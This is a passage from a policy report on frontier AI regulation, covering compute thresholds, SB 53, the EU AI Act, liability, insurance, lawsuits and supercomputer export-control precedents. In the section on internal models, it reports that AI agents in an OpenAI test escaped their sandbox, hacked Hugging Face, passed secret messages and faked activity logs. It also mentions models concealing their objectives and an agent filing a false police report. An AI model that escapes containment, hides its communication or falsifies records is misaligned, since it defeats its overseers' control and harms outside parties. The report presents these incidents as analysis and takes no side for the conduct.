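Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's strongest models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence, because companies saw what had happened to Anthropic. Conner also wrote this article, so the two pieces are one person's argument. But Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration and comes from the other side of politics, reached a similar conclusion. In Hyperdimensional he called the order a disguised system of compulsory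 approval and said that June's events had proved him right.

GPT-5.6 is strong evidence of licensing in practice, since OpenAI held the model back when officials asked and released it widely when they agreed. It is weaker evidence about the law, because OpenAI complied and no court had to decide whether the government could have stopped the release. The newsletter also considers the opposite outcome, in which nothing forces companies to take part and the framework stops mattering.

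If companies do treat it as a licence, the trigger in practice is whatever worries the officials in office at the time. A classified score may guide them, but a developer can neither check the score nor appeal against it. Conner worries about favouritism. For example, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and withhold it from the other. He objects to secret and unlimited power over releases, but he still wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction.

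### How well compute tracks capability

The other rules depend on compute. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was one of the leading models of early 2025. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model it built R1 from, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed for Larch's chips, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold. The figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, as most thresholds would.

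Even a well-chosen compute threshold becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. Developers could then reach the level that had worried the government without crossing either the American or the European threshold. Falling hardware prices would also let more companies cross the thresholds with models that were no longer remarkable.

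Something like this seems to have happened by December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that month that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic appears to count training compute much as California does.

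The California legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems, but the law's duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents apply to "frontier models". A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under the law, even if it leads the field and its developer is a large company. Anthropic publishes assessments of its models anyway, but an equally efficient rival would have no legal duty to do so.

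The disclosure applies to most of the models, but not all. A commenter on backslashN's post notes that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, California's threshold still covers the models that matter most but misses many of those just behind them.

Outsiders had no way to check how much compute companies used for training. On 30 November, four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs partly because leading models took about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He may be right about other companies, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. But Anthropic doesn't have its rivals' figures either, because the companies keep them secret. A regulator that relies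 on compute therefore needs the power to demand records, as the European Commission has.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model uses while it works, which training thresholds don't count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, and usually limits how much computing they may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how raising the limit changes the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the field appears to be moving. Its researchers had found in March 2026 that modest limits made models look weaker at hacking than they were. The same model can fall on either side of a capability line, depending on the limit the tester sets. This affects the American benchmark as well as the compute laws, because whoever sets the benchmark's pass mark also has to decide how much computing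 a model may use on the test.

The EU is better placed than California to deal with these problems, because the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below its threshold. SB 53 doesn't allow this, so a capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside the law until the legislature changes the threshold. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke about the figures, wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. He expects the gap to widen as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms.

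### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead regulating companies that pass a threshold such as $1 billion a year in research spending. This is called *entity-based regulation*, and bank supervisors already use it. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face the strictest supervision, whatever products they sell.

An entity-based rule would avoid many of the problems with compute-based rules. It could cover every model a large developer makes, including unreleased ones and cheap ones that outperform expensive ones. A company could tell whether the rule applied by looking at last year's accounts, which auditors already check. The rule would also suit duties that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting employees who report dangers or guarding against theft.

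A rule based on research spending would do worse with a small company that produced a dangerous model by distillation or with a new algorithm. California's SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law. People would also dispute what counts as research spending, because a car maker or an advertising company may spend $1 billion a year on AI without building models near the frontier.

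SB 53 combines the two approaches. Lawmakers added the revenue test to spare start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A developer has the heaviest duties only if it passes both tests, which exempts more companies than either test would alone. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would count as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would avoid those duties.

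Anthropic's 2026 proposal would close that gap. It would cover developers that meet both a compute threshold, which the company has set at 10²⁵ since June, and a size threshold, based on either revenue or research spending. Sacks objects that 10²⁵ would impose costs on smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage. The size threshold addresses much of this objection, because a start-up that trained a large model would still be exempt. It does less for a company that has just crossed the size threshold and has to compete with companies fifty times bigger.

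McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training has kept so many of its models below the old one. This counts in the proposal's favour, though the company already does much of what the law would require. In October someone leaked a draft bill based on the proposal. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices, and that it did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people read a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants, and that he would not accept its terms even as a compromise.

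### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model for months before anyone outside sees it. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came from an internal test at OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, got out through an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside.

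SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Lawmakers exempted these assessments from the public disclosure rules, and they remain confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis.

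The duty to report incidents did not apply to the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. McCandlish blames the reliance on 10²⁶ FLOP for leaving the case outside the rules, while KQED and Mission Local point to the definition of an incident. The text bears out KQED and Mission Local. Even for a model far above 10²⁶, SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

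- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk

Nobody died in the attack and the damage was small, so only the last category, which covers deception, might have applied. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The category excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED reads this as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue that deceiving OpenAI was a separate behaviour outside the exclusion. The state would still have had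 to show that the deception greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers had narrowed several of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so projected harm does not trigger them.

Californians therefore learned about the attack from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators, not through the state's reporting system. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May, and they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked. Later in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for fully automated AI research, which would happen almost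 entirely inside companies.

Trump's order does little about internal models. A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the government gets its 30 days of access just before a release to partners, so the period never starts if the company never plans a release.

The EU AI Act mostly applies once a developer places a model on the market. According to its recitals, which explain lawmakers' intent, a model that a company uses only for internal processes is generally not on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

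The Commission may soon find out how far the research exemption goes. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach.

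There are two possible objections to that argument. The first is that Article 2 does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real companies. But the Act defines that phrase as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not describe an escape well. The second is that the exemption applies only before a model is on the market, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 in stages in the same weeks that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI had already supplied the model to European customers, the Commission could argue that the developer's duties to reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. This argument would not work for the stronger model that took part in the attack, because OpenAI had not yet released it.

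## Liability law and harms that have not yet happened

None of these laws would compensate the hospital in the earlier example, where a criminal used the fictional model Larch to break into its network. The hospital would have to sue. A court awards compensation only after somebody has suffered harm, which seems to suit people who want to wait for a demonstration, but liability still involves prediction. A judge often has to decide what harm the developer should have predicted, and a developer that expects lawsuits has to predict harm too.

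### Negligence and the Hand formula

A hospital that sues for negligence has to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the break-in. American lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour, and the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

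*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use Larch to do $20 billion in damage, an expected loss of $20 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $6 million a year would halve the chance and so prevent $10 million in expected damage, which makes the developer negligent if it goes without. A second system costs $8 million a year and would halve the remaining risk, which saves only $5 million, so the developer can decline it without being negligent.

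This is the same arithmetic as the break-even model for early rules, but a court does it after the accident, when hindsight distorts the estimate of how likely the accident was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the question in advance thought so, but 57% of those told that the flood had happened called the city negligent for not paying. Juries also rarely see numbers for *P* and *L*. They usually hear a description of reasonable care and decide whether the company met it.

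The hospital must also show that the break-in would not have happened anyway. Existing tools could find nine of the eleven flaws that Larch found in its tests. If the criminal used one of those nine, the developer can argue that its model made no difference. Marginal risk, which Casado wanted governments to measure before writing new rules, therefore already matters in an ordinary lawsuit, where the victim must prove it.

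### When a developer has published a forecast

Courts generally hold a careless company responsible only for the kinds of harm that it could have foreseen. This matters when a criminal did the damage, because the company will blame the criminal. AI developers have made that defence harder by publishing so many warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the document that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, in which the company tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people could misuse its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure.

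American courts usually let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. A hospital suing the company would not need a forecast of its exact case, since foreseeability normally concerns the general type of harm. A warning about attacks on infrastructure would probably be close enough, but a remark about existential risk would help the hospital much less.

A forecast still proves only part of the case. The hospital has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and a sentence in a share prospectus gives neither its cost nor the probability of an attack without it. Companies also have reason to list every conceivable danger, because investors can sue them over omissions. A test result is better evidence. If a developer had rated a model "high" for hacking ability under its own framework and released it without the safeguards the framework required, a jury would have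 evidence of both the model's measured ability and the developer's failure to keep its commitment.

This gives developers a reason to stop writing forecasts down, the problem that Casper and colleagues raised about internal emails. American evidence law addresses a similar problem with repairs. If a company repairs a dangerous product after an accident, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent, so the company needn't delay the repair to avoid creating evidence. A company that records a danger before an accident has no protection this strong.

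A developer that made no forecasts could still be found negligent, because courts consider what a careful company would have known. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for coal barges lost in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather forecasts. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Hand thought a whole industry could fall short of reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for ignoring its rivals' published warnings.

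### Strict liability

In the example, a careful developer buys the first monitoring system and leaves $10 million a year of expected damage in place. Under negligence law, the victims bear that loss. Strict liability would move it to the developer, which would then have to consider whether to release Larch. If Larch made a profit of $7 million a year, the developer would withdraw it. That would be good if the profit reflected most of Larch's value to society, but bad if its users gained far more than they paid.

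American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and the usual example is blasting with explosives. Under the current *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

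Whether frontier AI meets the second condition depends on how a court describes the activity. Using a chatbot is common, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. The first condition is harder to meet. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose product had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. An AI developer could argue the same about most accidents so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, which better containment might have stopped.

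The best reply may come from the developers. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned in its filing that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. If careful developers can't tell whether a model is safe, care is not enough, and the first condition looks easier to meet. A court's decision would then rest partly on a forecast of how well the safety methods would work on models like the one before it.

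### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their harm, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

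Two rules help people who sue over complicated technology. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity would make this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

The directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its network, and Hugging Face could not have used it either. A patient injured during the attack on the hospital might have a claim.

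A manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it does not matter whether the company itself knew. The relevant time includes both the product's release and the period when it remained under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it, and may therefore have to act on what researchers learn after release. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it in the public interest.

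How much the defence protects AI companies depends on what counts as discovering a defect. An English judge considered the same defence, under the 1985 directive, in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could show which bags did. The judge rejected the defence even for that period, because the risk was known.

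A European court that followed this reasoning might reject a developer's defence that it could not have found the exact prompt that defeated its model's safeguards, because users are known to find such prompts. The defence would still cover kinds of defect that nobody had described. Each published forecast of a new type of failure would therefore narrow the defence a little for every developer.

### A company that cannot pay

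All these rules assume the company can pay. Suppose a developer could raise $20 billion before going bankrupt and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year.

| Damage if the accident happens | Expected loss to society, per year | Expected cost to the developer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $20 million |

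A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be worth buying in the last two cases, but the developer would lose money on it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because shareholders can lose their investment but rarely anything more. Liability could not be enforced after an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

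Insurance already falls short on sums much smaller than the cost of a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and that its insurance did not cover the whole amount. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance as the lawsuits against it might require. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

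Ordinary claims could also use up the money a company would need to compensate victims of a catastrophe. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) raises the possibility of OpenAI going bankrupt, after several states obtained a $16.7 billion settlement from Facebook over social media addiction. A company already near bankruptcy has even less to lose from a catastrophe.

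### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. When a model causes a smaller harm, he would have the court add punitive damages for the larger, uninsurable harm that the developer's conduct risked but did not cause. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement.

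In the last row of the table, the developer could not pay $480 billion of the damage. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, that is an expected loss of $480 million a year. Suppose Larch also causes about ten smaller accidents a year, like the attack on the hospital, each costing $4 million. A court could spread the $480 million over them, so that the hospital received $4 million in compensation and $48 million in punitive damages.

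Weil's rule gives the developer a much stronger reason to be careful. A safeguard that halved both the small accidents and the large risk would save the developer about $30 million a year under ordinary liability and $270 million under Weil's rule. The second figure is also the safeguard's value to society.

The rule works only if the small accidents and the catastrophe have common causes. Stopping Larch from hacking hospitals may also reduce the chance that it helps someone shut down a power grid, but might do nothing about a model that deceives its developer. Weil would therefore adjust the damages according to how much precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the risk of the greater one. If no smaller accidents preceded a catastrophe, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award damages for that risk.

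American constitutional law is another obstacle. In the example, punitive damages are twelve times compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside the hospital's lawsuit. Weil hopes legislatures would act if courts did not, but a statute would also have to satisfy the Constitution.

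The punitive damages also depend on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, and would be ten times larger if the jury accepted a hospital expert's estimate of 1 in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such estimates apply here as much as to legislation. A court would at least hear both sides' experts and could revise the figure from one case to the next. But two companies could pay very different sums for the same conduct because their juries believed different forecasters.

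### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have to forecast the risk of accidents, and would lose money if their forecasts were too low. This gives them a reason to inspect developers and charge more for risky models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they can't insure. A large enough insurance requirement would therefore work like a licence that insurers issue or refuse.

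Insurers may not yet be able to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. EconoFact explains that they lack reliable data on large AI losses. Semafor compares their position with the 2010s, when they had little history of cyberattacks to draw on and lost heavily, then raised premiums, narrowed their coverage and built better models of the risk. They made these changes over years of moderate losses, but an AI catastrophe might happen without smaller losses first. A law requiring $100 billion of cover now would probably amount to a ban on frontier AI, even if the legislature didn't intend one.

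Congress had the same difficulty with nuclear power when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, so the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped the industry's liability at the total. The industry later replaced most of the government's share. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability nearly strict.

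Nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents through a shared pool, which gives them a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. A similar pool could give AI companies a reason to check each other's containment. But perhaps only five or six companies would share the cost, compared with more than ninety reactors in the nuclear industry, and a flaw common to several models could affect every contributor at once.

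The liability cap is the weakest part of the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent for AI. A $500 billion accident would be about thirty times the size of the nuclear compensation pool, so operators still have too little incentive to prevent one, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damages above the cap. Congress accepted the cap to get the nuclear industry started. AI companies have attracted investment without a cap, so a legislature could copy the Act's compulsory insurance and leave the cap out.

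### Asking a court to act before the harm

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let California's attorney general seek penalties before a disaster only if a developer had broken the law and the violation had caused death, injury or property damage, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. In August 2024, lawmakers had narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, partly on Anthropic's advice.

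The bill did not define "imminent". The term would probably have covered a model that had helped a tester through the steps of making a pathogen and whose weights were about to go online, but not a forecast that agents might build a dangerous botnet within 6 to 12 months. Although the provision applied before harm occurred, in practice the attorney general would have needed evidence close to a demonstration.

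Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco in November 2026. The nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and from letting AI direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business that engages, or proposes to engage, in unlawful or unfair practices.

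Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two of them, deploying systems that hack outsiders and systems that can escape control, involve things AI agents have already done. For the other three, the nonprofits rely mainly on projections: self-improvement, the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks.

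Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the defendants for its projections. It cites Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". The nonprofits also list incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

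The quotations are good evidence that the companies took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that a particular company's next model will cause a catastrophe. Amodei was speaking about the future of AI as a whole, and Altman made his remark before OpenAI had built anything. A judge also has to find that the threatened harm is probable enough to justify an order, and a 25% chance over an unstated period is hard to apply to one company's next training run.

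### Standing and imminence

A plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute. In American federal courts, the injury must have happened or be imminent, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". A risk of extinction is an especially difficult basis for standing because everyone bears it equally.

The nonprofits sued in a state court, where that federal test does not apply. But since a 2004 ballot measure, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from each company's models. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors'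 association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. A year later the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" when it rejected a similar argument from medical groups that opposed an abortion drug.

So the nonprofits may well establish standing with a modest present injury and then ask the court to prevent an enormous future one. A similar approach established standing in 1978, when people living near planned nuclear plants challenged the Price-Anderson cap in the Supreme Court. They had standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and they did not have to show that an accident was likely, but they lost the case.

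The nonprofits are more likely to fail on the substance. It is not illegal to develop a more capable model, so a judge would have to find the work unfair or a public nuisance, then define "more capable" precisely enough for companies to obey. California courts can also decline cases under this law that would require them to decide complex economic policy better left to legislators. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case by 13 November.

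Companies can also be sued for slowing down voluntarily. AI users have sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies broke competition law when they publicly agreed to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Amodei had anticipated this problem when he asked for government help with such agreements.

### The states' suits over past harms

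State governments have mostly sued over harm they say has already happened. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and alleged that the chatbot had addicted minors, aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Florida also wants the court to find that OpenAI created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

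Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In separate but coordinated suits, they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections suited to users' ages. People who say its products harmed them have also filed more than a dozen suits. In January, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, agreed to settle a case linked to a teenager's suicide (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026).

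These cases avoid most of the obstacles that the nonprofits face. State laws authorise attorneys general to sue without showing that they were injured themselves. In a deception case, the court compares what a company told customers with what its product did, which doesn't require a forecast. Causation is the difficult question, since a jury will have to decide how much a conversation with ChatGPT contributed to a death.

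The states are now using these stronger claims about past harm to seek limits on future AI as well. In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Some of the October suits seek to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Iowa has a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. A judge might accept that ChatGPT hurt teenagers and still ask what that has to do with OpenAI's internal AI research.

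Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made it, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but it probably did not cause the pause, because OpenAI had already put its largest planned run on hold in August.

### Where liability fits

Liability law best supports waiting to regulate when a harm is limited, victims can trace it to a model, and the developer can pay for it. Most of the harms in the states' suits meet these conditions, except that they are hard to trace. Litigation also produces evidence, because a company has to hand over internal documents that disclosure laws may not cover. But litigation is slow. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages until 2008, when it cut them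 from the jury's $5 billion to about $500 million. A company that expected the same delay and reduction would not be strongly deterred.

People who want to act on projected capabilities need more than ordinary liability for losses that would bankrupt the developer. Compulsory insurance is the most practical option, because a legislature can require only as much coverage as insurers will sell and raise the amount as they learn more. The damages Weil proposes would come closer to the true cost of the risk, but they depend on courts changing settled doctrine and agreeing on how probable the harm is. A suit to halt development would leave a single state judge to make a decision that Congress has so far avoided, and that judge would have no power over developers in other countries.

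Liability could also take effect under an if-then rule. A law could apply ordinary negligence rules to developers until a model passed a stated test, such as one for hacking ability. It could then make them strictly liable for harm of that kind and require a minimum amount of insurance. Developers would not need permission to release a model, and one that expected its model to pass the test would have time to look for an insurer. The law would need a test that developers could not easily avoid taking, because passing it would cost them money and give them a reason to understate their models' abilities.

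## Precedents from dual-use technology law

Lawmakers regulated dangerous technologies long before AI, often based on forecasts. The Congressional Research Service likens the frontier models in President Trump's June 2026 order to sensors, lasers and avionics, which exporting countries jointly control under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. Older cases are more instructive, because enough time has passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

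### Supercomputers

The United States has long restricted exports of fast computers, which can help engineers design nuclear weapons and simulate their explosions. In the 1990s the restrictions applied to computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) traces how that limit changed. The figures from 1996 onwards are for "tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

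| Date of the change | Speed above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

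The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. A new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1992 limit.

The 1996 change relaxed the rule on the basis of a forecast. A Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in November 1995 that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. It predicted that the same would be true of machines up to 7,000 MTOPS by 1997, and the administration set its civilian limit at that level. Officials projected how easily a foreign buyer could get a fast computer, and paid much less attention to what the buyer might do with it.

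The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found little evidence for this. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Stanford researchers assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after two years on open sale. They estimated that tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. The departments had also asked how other countries could use such computers militarily, but the researchers couldn't say because the government did not collect the data systematically. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

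GAO's own enquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Energy Department finished its assessment of the danger in June 1998, two and a half years after the export controls changed, and concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme the most. By then, computer export licences had fallen from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

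Two years later GAO judged the controls ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters of ordinary machines that reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. A foreign laboratory could therefore exceed the limit by linking unrestricted machines. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure, partly because it did not account for clusters. Clusters were not a perfect substitute for a single powerful computer, though. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, stressed that a cluster was harder to run than to build.

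In 2002, officials raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because they expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips to be widely available soon. But GAO found that only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a system, IT World Canada reported.

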